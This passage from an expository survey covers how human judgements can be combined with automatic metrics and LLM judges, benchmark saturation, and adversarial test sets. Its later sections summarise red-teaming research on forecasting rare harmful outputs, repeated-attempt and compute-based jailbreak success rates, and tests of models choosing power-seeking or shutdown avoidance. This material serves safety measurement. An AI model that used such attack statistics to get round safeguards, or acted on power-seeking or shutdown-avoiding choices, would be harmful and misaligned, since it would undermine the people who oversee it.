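At these rates, the 157-hour comparison would take between 128 and 142 hours. The team also simulated real campaigns by repeatedly drawing small samples of the human scores, and found that metrics with higher ratios did save more judgements. The saving is small, and it looks slightly larger than an organiser could count on because the best metric was chosen in hindsight.

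The figures are low because a metric can correlate well with human scores by giving low scores to texts that all systems translate badly. Comparing systems on the same text removes that shared difficulty, and the metric must then distinguish better from worse translations of that text, which is harder. In the Czech–Ukrainian data, the average strength of metrics' correlation was 0.43 with the scores of individual systems and 0.25 with the differences between systems. Pairing and metrics thus partly remove the same noise, although pairing remained worthwhile in nearly every case the team examined.

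The metric that ranks systems best does not necessarily save the most human judgement. In the English–German data, COMET-20 had the highest soft pairwise accuracy of 31 metrics but saved 9.1%, compared with 15.5% for a version of MetricX that ranked sixth on accuracy. LLM judges that rank systems best but often give two translations the same round score could have the same weakness. The GEMBA judges in these datasets saved between 6% and 9%.

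More recent judges may save more. In WMT's 2026 results, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a pairwise difference Pearson of 0.736, which when squared would suggest a saving of 54%. But this measure pools all pairs of systems, so a judge also scores higher for detecting that one system is much worse than another. COMETKiwi's pooled correlation in the English–Chinese data was 0.600, which would suggest a saving of 36%, almost twice the 18.6% in the table. The 2026 data must also have been easier in this respect, because chrF reached 0.601 on it, while its formula reached only 0.14 to 0.30 on the six older datasets. The 54% is therefore too optimistic as a forecast, and the true saving could be much smaller.

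Very small human samples cause another problem, because the analyst has to estimate λ from them. In simulations with 20 human-scored segments and two equally good systems, the standard test gave a false positive up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend a permutation test for small samples. It swaps the two systems' labels on randomly chosen segments, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. This test kept false positives close to 5% but had somewhat lower power.

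### The factor-of-two limit

Better judges would raise the correlation, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. One such judge simply accepts every answer. It is right 90% of the time and completely useless, since its verdicts never vary. The most helpful judge with the same accuracy rejects all the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and mistakenly rejects another 10% that are right. A rejected answer is then equally likely to be right or wrong. The squared correlation between the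 verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so 1,000 human labels could become 556. For a model with accuracy θ of at least one half, the largest possible value is

ρ² = 1 − 1/(2θ)

which approaches one half as the model approaches perfection.

The theorem assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the judge is no more accurate than the model. The last assumption fits the evaluation of a new leading model, since few judges are more accurate than it is. It doesn't hold when a strong model judges a much weaker one.

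Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, provide evidence on both situations, although they did not set out to test the theorem. They had eight models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and to MMMU-Pro, which adds images. This gave 56 pairs of judge and model on each test, and the answer keys took the place of human labels. Their method first estimates how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers, then corrects its verdicts:

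accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

If a judge accepts 90% of a model's right answers, 10% of its wrong ones and 74% of all its answers, the model's accuracy is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 80%. Under ideal conditions, this method needed fewer labels than directly checking a random sample for only 6 of the 56 judge–model pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. It saved the most when GPT-5.5 judged the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where direct checking would have needed 1.45 times as many labels.

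These results look worse than they would with prediction-powered inference, because Choi and colleagues' error-rate method uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, while prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence of the model's accuracy. The two variance formulas imply that, with unlimited judge verdicts, if direct checking needs r times as many labels as the error-rate method, it needs at most 1 + r times as many as prediction-powered inference. For example, if a model is right 75% of the time and the judge correctly classifies 90% of its good answers and 90% of its bad ones, a comparison that takes 1,000 labels with direct checking takes 750 with the error-rate method and 429 with prediction-powered inference.

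In Choi and colleagues' data, prediction-powered inference could therefore have more than halved the labels needed for at most six of the 112 pairs. The largest reduction, by a factor of up to 2.45, was for a pair in which the judge was far stronger than the model. That pair doesn't contradict the theorem because it falls outside its assumptions. A somewhat more accurate judge was not enough to reduce the labels much. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but accepting every answer would have been right about 80.5% of the time. The ratio r was 0.25, which limits the reduction in labels to 20%.

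In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a judge's error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They acknowledge that this test has somewhat less power than prediction-powered inference, but it shows developers which kind of mistake the judge makes. By their formula, adding verdicts from the judge soon stops helping. Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, and there are 10,000 verdicts but only 100 human labels. If the model's true failure rate is at the limit, about 98% of the remaining variance comes from estimating the judge's error rates on those 100 labels, so a million more verdicts would barely change the result.

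Choosing which answers to label might also get past the limit. In the earlier example, the ideal judge never accepted a wrong answer, so people could label only the answers it rejected. About 111 labels would then give the same precision as 1,000 random ones. In practice, nobody could know that the accepted answers were all correct without checking some of them, and each check would reduce the number of labels saved.

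Choi and colleagues tested a version of this that needs no judge, grouping GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. A plain random sample of 200 would give about 2.8, so grouping needs roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same error. The theoretically best allocation reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41. Giving every group the same number of labels raised it to 4.56, because most answers were in a few large groups that then got too few labels.

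The theorem constrains translation scores less, because they are graded and its definition of a judge's accuracy does not apply to them. Even so, the best metrics in Gao and colleagues' data reduced the number of human judgements needed by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.23. For translation in those years, the weakness of the metrics limited the savings far more than any theoretical bound did.

### What the methods assume

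These calculations all require the scored texts to represent the texts the organiser cares about. WMT's 2025 raters concentrated on segments that the systems had translated differently, so M_scored and M_rest can differ systematically. Suppose the metric exaggerates A's lead by 3 points on the segments that people scored and by 1 point on the others. With λ = 0.5, the adjustment then makes A's lead 1 point too small, and scoring more segments of the same kind won't correct it. An organiser can still favour informative segments by giving them a higher, known probability of random selection and weighting each selected segment by the inverse of its probability.

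For the same reason, last year's human scores cannot correct a metric's bias on this year's systems, so people have to score some of each new system's output.

The formulas also treat segments as independent, but segments from the same document often share difficulties. If a test set has five segments per document and their score differences have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large as the formula assumes. Detecting a 2-point gap would then take about 1,400 segments instead of 784. Using more documents with fewer segments from each reduces the problem, but raters then lose the context that helped professionals notice inconsistent translations.

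These methods are unbiased only relative to the raters who supply the scores. If raters share a preference for confident wrong answers, prediction-powered inference will estimate that preference more precisely, and the narrower confidence interval will make the mistake look better established. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by using tests with answer keys, which the organiser of a translation evaluation doesn't have.

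## Adversarially built and deliberately hard test sets

How many judgements a comparison needs also depends on which texts the organiser chooses. Suppose system A is 10 points better than system B on the most difficult tenth of texts, and the two are level on the rest. A's overall lead is 1 point, and under the earlier assumptions raters would have to score 3,136 segments to confirm it. If the organiser could identify the difficult texts in advance and use only those, about 125 segments would be enough to confirm the 10-point lead, even if scores on them were twice as noisy.

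As systems improve, they all handle more of the texts well, so a random sample contains fewer and fewer items that can separate them.

### How common saturation is

A test is saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best systems and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method. For each one they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅:

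R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of items, and R is the gap between the two models divided by an estimate of its random error. The index is near 1 if chance could easily explain the gap and near 0 if the gap is clear. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on the √n in the formula. The usual standard error uses n, but the team wanted to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. A benchmark with 1,000 items on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88% has an index of 0.75, which counts as high saturation. With n instead of √n, the index would be about 0.0001, because 1,000 items are enough to detect a gap of four points. When the team made this change across all the benchmarks, their order stayed much the same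 (a Spearman correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are the most saturated than of how many are saturated.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this simple trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, but this follows partly from the saturation formula. Keeping the test items private made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones.

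Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age. One of the study's examples is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) has since reported a score of 97.5% on the benchmark's first version.

Translation test sets can also become too easy to show real differences in quality. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on one of Cohere's translation models, had people mark errors in the same system's translations of WMT's 2024 and 2026 test sets. The report calls the 2024 set "nearly solved" for widely spoken languages, and says that when real errors are rare, differences in XCOMET scores mostly reflect which wording the metric scores higher. Some of the raters differed between the two sets, so the comparison is approximate.

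### Writing items that fool a model

Researchers began to build deliberately hard tests well before chatbots. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test. To write it, a program changed key words in a question about the passage, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement, which crowd workers then corrected. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence said that Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and a model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. The average score of 16 published models fell from 75% to 36%, while human readers' scores fell far less.

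The models had evidently been matching words instead of reading closely, which had not been apparent from their ordinary scores. A model trained on the altered passages learned to ignore a misleading sentence at the end, but it failed almost as often as before when Jia and Liang put the sentence at the beginning and drew the false answers from a different list.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) had people write the difficult items themselves, with a model responding as they worked. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The procedure was as follows:

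1. A writer receives a passage and one of the three labels.
2. The writer composes a statement that fits the label but might fool the model.
3. The model labels the statement at once. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to a limit.
4. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why the intended label is correct.
5. Other people label the statement. If they agree with the writer, it can go into the test set.
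6. The researchers train a stronger model, using the new items as well, and start another round.

The team ran three rounds. In the first, writers appeared to fool the model in about 30% of attempts, but only 18% remained after the checks. In the second, against a stronger model, the figures were 17% and 8%. Each verified success also took an average of 6.4 attempts, up from 3.4 in the first round. With a better model, then, each hard item takes more attempts to produce, and a larger share of the model's apparent failures are doubtful items.

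Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a public website, described in *Dynabench*. Visitors tried to fool models on four tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection, and the organisers could replace a model when a better one appeared. Because the test changes as the models do, it should saturate more slowly than a fixed one. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench as an example of this design but don't measure whether it saturates more slowly.

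Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a more systematic method, called CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy*. A tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as understanding negation, and writes templates that produce many simple items for each. Some items have an obvious right answer. Others come in pairs that should get the same result, such as two sentences that differ only in a person's name. The team tested commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", each program was wrong at least 90% of the time.

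CheckList items don't have to fool any particular model, so testers also learn what a model does well. However, the method finds only weaknesses that someone thinks to test for. In a trial, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

### Difficulty sampling at WMT

WMT needs natural texts in many languages, so in 2025 it selected difficult ones instead of having people write them. It used a method from Proietti and colleagues (2025), in which an improved version of the Sentinel-src metric reads only the source text and predicts how well systems will translate it. Kocmi and colleagues report that the organisers scored every paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality. People then removed texts that were hard to translate only because they were garbled.

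The organisers applied the method only to speech, news and social media, because they had too few texts of other kinds. For the speech texts, they collected about 2,700 videos per language, discarded 90% of the clips by sampling, and kept about a third of the rest after checking them by hand. The table averages the human scores for the best system over 11 language pairs from English. It leaves out Maasai, where even the best scores were below 20.

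| Kind of text | Selected for difficulty | Best system's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Literary | no | 94.5 |
| Social media | yes | 89.0 |
| News | yes | 87.5 |
| Speech | yes | 82.8 |

Literary texts scored highest in 10 of the 11 pairs, which surprised the organisers, since literature is supposed to be hard to translate. They suggest that one reason is that these texts were not sampled for difficulty. Another is that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice. The English literary texts were also two chapters of a single amateur story, which may have been easy to translate.

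The table can't show how much difference the sampling made. Speech probably scored lowest because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. A fair test would have raters score selected and unselected texts from the same source, but WMT did not do this. Systems still had room to differ in score, because even the best one often scored below 90 on a segment, although for most segments at least one system scored 90 or more.

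Texts chosen to be hard for systems are also harder for people. Kocmi and colleagues note that difficulty sampling made it harder to get good human references, which the older metrics depend on.

### Test suites for particular weaknesses

WMT also invites outside teams to submit test suites, sets of texts that each test one aspect of translation. The teams do their own scoring. WMT (2026) explains that a seriously misleading sentence among excellent ones can become "hidden in the average". The six suites in 2025 contained 72,449 source segments, far more than the main test.

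A suite for English to Russian had 465 handmade items covering 55 linguistic phenomena. Even the best systems sometimes kept English word order or translated fixed phrases literally, as beginners in translation courses do. Another suite used 1,000 product reviews written in the first person, because Russian and Serbian often reveal the writer's gender where English doesn't. Most systems made the writers mostly male, and none favoured female writers overall. Seven systems in each language were close to balanced, partly because they favoured men for some products and women for others. Averaging hid the bias in both the ordinary quality scores and the overall gender score.

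A system's rank could also vary widely between test suites. In English to Icelandic, a commercial service that WMT calls ONLINE-G came first on European legal terminology but 31st on informal Reddit posts. Human raters did not score it in the main contest.

The Reddit suite produced some of the largest changes in rank, but these may reflect its scoring more than the quality of the systems. In English to Russian, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place with human raters to 13th on this suite, while Laniqo rose from 16th to third. The suite used CometKiwi to score translations, and this metric rewarded some systems for copying words such as "mooooorreeee" instead of translating them. Laniqo had also refined its translations with metrics. Difficult test sets need scoring that works on difficult texts, where automatic metrics are often least reliable.

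### Automatic searches for hard texts

Other teams use programs to find or write hard texts, which is cheaper than asking people to. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) looks for the most difficult of about 3,000 topics, with up to 25 English texts on each. Several systems, including Google Translate and Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the texts into four languages, and an LLM judge's scores determine which topics are hard. *HardMTBench* (2026) contains 10,000 Chinese–English pairs, divided equally among 12 subjects such as history and news. The selection excluded any pair with an automatic hardness score below 50 out of 100.

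*Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) describes a method that makes a text harder to translate step by step. One example starts with a pilot's message about practising "stalls and coffin corner" (coffin corner is a dangerous combination of speed and altitude). After several additions, the pilot wants to "nail it on the checkride", a test flight, which the German translation renders as "Prüfungsfahrt", a word that suggests a driving test. At this step, Gemini's score fell from 95% to 85% and MetricX's from 87% to 74%. When the next version added the word "exam", Gemini's score returned to 95%, while MetricX's stayed low.

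If a metric defines what counts as difficult, the search will miss texts whose bad translations the metric scores highly. It may also collect good translations that the metric scores poorly. People therefore still need to check at least a sample of the results.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) again relies on people, letting anyone contribute texts, images, audio or video that strong models translate badly. The collection remains open as models improve. In one example, a model has to translate "The file could not be saved. Please try again." into German in fewer than 20 characters. GPT-5.4 Mini's answer had 38. The human solution, "Nicht gespeichert." ("Not saved."), drops half the message to fit. The example's verification rule checks only the length, so it would also accept a short but wrong answer.

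### Tests that adapt to the model

A set that is hard for today's best model may be useless for a small one, which will fail nearly every item. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, therefore propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which gives each model items that it passes about half the time. It uses the Rasch model from educational testing, where a model has an ability θ, an item has a difficulty β, and

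P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of passing, P, is 50%. If its ability is 3 units higher, P is 95%. The item gives P × (1 − P) units of information about the model's ability, which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.02 when P is 98%. One item with a 50% chance of passing therefore gives about as much information as 13 items with a 98% chance.

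The team built separate scales for four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and keeping to a correct answer under pressure from the user. Nine open models answered each item 40 times. The team kept items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and estimated each item's difficulty. A new model then gets items close to its estimated ability. If it is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search program makes new items at the new model's level by adding complications, such as a length limit or a role-play, to basic requests. The reference models answer these items too, which places the items on the existing scale.

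The method worked reasonably well within the range of the nine reference models but less well outside it. The team tested five new models on the four behaviours, and seven of the 20 results fell outside that range. For phi-4's refusal of harmful requests, adding new items gave an ability of 2.26 or 2.80, depending on which old items the team also included. The reported standard errors, all below 0.05, greatly understate this uncertainty. The strongest model of 2026 would be even harder to measure. If all nine reference models fail an item every time, the team can't tell from their answers how difficult it is.

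The Rasch model assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every model, so it has the same weakness as the earlier correction for text difficulty.

### Averages that hide weak topics

A hard test can still give a misleading average if one topic supplies most of its items. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY for detecting this. Their method divides a benchmark into k topics by grouping questions to which a model responds similarly. If topic i makes up a share wᵢ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, and μ is the overall accuracy, then

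pᵢ = wᵢ × e^(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), divided by the sum of these values over all topics

HARMONY = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

where b is based on how widely the topic scores typically spread. HARMONY is 1 if the topics are equally large and the model does equally well on each. It falls if a few topics dominate or if some scores lie far from the average.

The team measured 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models, then removed very similar questions from each benchmark. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high HARMONY, stayed about the same. Scores on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, shifted substantially. The number of questions on each topic could alone have changed a developer's view of a model's medical knowledge.

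HARMONY does not show how serious a weakness is. Because b grows with the spread of the scores, a model that scores 90, 80, 80 and 70 on four equal topics gets the same value, 0.79, as one that scores 100, 80, 80 and 60. To judge whether a model is safe to use for a particular topic, readers still need its score on that topic.

### The objection from unrepresentative items

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. They objected, among other things, that this practice favours models whose mistakes differ from those of current models over models that make fewer mistakes. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, with only ten failures in common. If the organiser keeps just the questions that A fails, A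 scores 0% and B scores 90%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, writers had to fool a BERT model. That model scored 0% on the round's test set because the researchers kept only the examples it got wrong, but it scored about 87% on an ordinary test of the same task.

Selecting hard items also leaves out what models already do well. If every model understands simple negation, it disappears from the test, and if a later model gets it wrong, the test won't reveal it. Selection also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model gives the true answers to those 30 and answers 80% of the others correctly. It will be marked wrong on 224 questions, and if those are the ones selected, 13% of them will have wrong keys. If the model improves to 95%, the share rises to 38%. OpenAI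 found something similar in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these concerns in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models to filter out easy items. The filtered sets were harder for all the models, but their ranking could change depending on which model was used as the filter. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed.

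Supporters of adversarial tests have partial answers. Having other people check each item, as in *Adversarial NLI*, removes many items with wrong answer keys, though it may also remove valid items that the checkers find too hard. Using several models to find failures spreads the disadvantage among them. In the example with A and B, a test made from both models' failures has 190 questions, and each model gets 47% of them right. But a third model that is no better, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would score about 90%. Organisers therefore shouldn't rank models that helped to select the items against models that didn't.

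WMT's difficulty sampling avoids the most direct form of this problem, since its estimator never sees the competing systems' translations. But the estimator was trained on scores for earlier systems, so it may miss texts that are hard only for newer ones. *TACTICS* (2026) suggests choosing texts to cover a list of phenomena from a translation style guide. This includes known difficulties without relying on any system's failures, but the mix of texts still doesn't match what users translate.

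The most convincing reply is that hard tests and ordinary ones have different purposes. A random sample of users' texts is the right basis for estimating how well a system will serve those users on average, but it may not distinguish between the best systems. A hard set can do that and show developers what to fix. If each text had a known probability of being selected, an organiser can reweight the results to estimate performance on ordinary texts. Items that people write to fool a model have no such probability, so reweighting can't turn scores on them into an estimate of everyday quality.

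A score of 40% on an adversarial test therefore means that the model fails 60% of the items selected for that test, not 60% of ordinary requests. Each verified failure shows that a particular mistake is possible. A score of 95% on the same test is good evidence that the model has overcome most of those weaknesses, as long as its developers did not train it on similar items. Jia and Liang's retrained model had learned to handle one form of their test, but a small change to the test made it fail again.

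## Estimating rare and worst-case failures

A hard test set can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will meet it. An average score doesn't show this either, because rare failures barely change it. Suppose a translation service makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 100,000 sentences, such as dropping the "not" from "do not take with alcohol". Even if raters gave each of those translations 0 out of 100, the service's average would fall by at most 0.001 points. But if the service translated 10 million sentences a day, it would make the mistake about 100 times a day.

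### The rule of three

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to review a random sample of outputs. If a system fails at a rate p and the outputs are independent, the chance that n outputs contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

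| Failure rate to rule out | Outputs to review, all without a failure | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 50,000 hours |

The last row would take one person about 28 years of full-time work, about 24 times the rating time estimated for WMT's 14 ESA language pairs in 2025. The developer would have to start again for the next version of the model. Even one failure in a million may be too many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the use of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, one failure in a million means 1,000 failures daily.

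In practice, the test needs more outputs because reviewers overlook failures. If they catch only half, finding no failures in n outputs puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 6/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes six million outputs. A system that meets the target can also fail the test by chance. One that fails on average once in two million outputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of producing three million outputs without a failure.

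A developer who knows where the failures occur can avoid most of this work. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's questions are medical and all its dangerous answers are among them. If reviewers find no failures in 30,000 medical answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for medical questions, and therefore 1 in a million overall. This review takes 500 hours. However, the developer would have to review a very large sample of answers to the other 99% of questions to confirm that none are dangerous.

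### Directed search by people and by models

Developers can look for failures instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A skilled tester who notices a weakness can explore it with further requests, which random sampling doesn't do. But people usually need several attempts for each success, as they did in *Adversarial NLI* on a much simpler task, and they tend to look for the kinds of failure they already have in mind.

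Models can search for failures on a larger scale. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found tens of thousands of offensive chatbot replies by having one language model write the questions and a classifier flag the offensive answers. Jones and colleagues later used the same general strategy to write test queries.

Neither a red team's success rate nor a score on an adversarial test set measures how often a system fails in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss important ones by searching in the wrong place or settling on a poor solution.

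### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures from a small sample that contains none. Their method relies on a chatbot's ability to answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt might get a harmful one on the five-hundredth. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the share of its answers that show the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both passed a single test may have elicitation probabilities of one in 50 and one in a billion.

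The forecast works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of queries from the same source as those expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to much smaller shares, such as the riskiest query in 100,000.

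The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, for which the line in step 4 is approximately straight. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, a straight line means that

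−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fit. As an invented example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the riskiest reaches 0.1%. Every tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by 0.75:

| Number of queries, n | Forecast probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
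| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The developer has probably never seen a harmful answer, but among a million queries, they should expect one query that produces a harmful answer in about 1 of every 18 attempts.

To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For two Claude models and their untuned versions, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each sample.

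The method's forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for the bell curve. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the large misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute difference was below two percentage points. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

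Most of these experiments used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. The same instructions in different words didn't count. A smaller, more realistic test sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were then much closer, typically off by a factor of 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

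The team also forecast harmful choices that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that each gave a model a job, such as health assistant, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where no instructions in the sample had led the model to favour the harmful choice, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The improvement is small, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does on a real task.

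A harmful answer can also become likely across many queries even when it is very unlikely for each one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from samples of 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

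Because the line depends on only ten queries, one unusual query can shift it a lot. The method also can't account for queries unlike those in the sample. If the sample is entirely in English and the model fails more often in Welsh, the forecast will be too low however well the line fits. The team suggests that the method could extend to billions of queries, but the sets in its main tests were at most about a thousand times larger than the samples.

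### Risk under repeated attempts

An attacker whose request fails can try again, so the success rate of a single attempt understates the risk. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

The success rate observed over 100 attempts can miss rare failures. If a request never succeeds in those attempts, its estimated probability of success is zero, which implies that it would stay safe however many more attempts were made. But by the rule of three, 100 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%. A request that succeeds 0.3% of the time has a 74% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

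Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters to the results of the first n attempts. One of the parameters, α, determines how quickly the share of requests still resisting attack shrinks:

share broken by N attempts = 1 − (1 − share broken by n attempts) × (n/N)^α

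If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × (100/1,000)^0.3, or about 80%.

The team tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges.

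| Attack | Obvious estimate | Feng and colleagues' estimate | Measured at 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| B | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| C | 97.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Attack B was less successful than attack A on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth, so a developer who tested only single attempts would have spent time defending against the wrong one.

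The average error makes the method look slightly better than it is, because in five of the 12 combinations the measured rate was above 98%, which left little room for error. The forecasts were too low in nine of the 12, and underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, although the largest was only six points.

A bigger problem is that an automatic judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and its mistakes also accumulate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If these mistakes are independent, 63% of requests will appear to succeed within 1,000 attempts. In one of the combinations Feng and colleagues tested, the success rate was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. Their method therefore accurately predicts the success rate a judge will report, which may differ from the rate a person would find.

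### Risk against the attacker's computation

One attack may need far more computation per attempt than another, and counting attempts hides this difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average computation used per request. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers rate a lock or a code by the work needed to break it.

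The table shows how much computation two attacks needed to succeed on half of the requests, in trillions of arithmetic operations per request. The models are three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

| Model size | Cheapest attack | Most expensive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 399.7 |

The harder attack took 20 times as much effort against the largest model as against the smallest, but the easier attack took less than three times as much. An attacker would use the easier one, so the larger model offers much less extra protection than the right-hand column suggests.

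Further training did not always make models harder to attack. Tulu 3 is an open model released at several stages of training. The attack that needed the fewest resources succeeded on 50% of requests within ten attempts after the first stage and on 90% after the last. A version of Qwen3 with extra safety training resisted two of the attacks better than the ordinary version, but the third attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Within a single model, the resources needed for an attack varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

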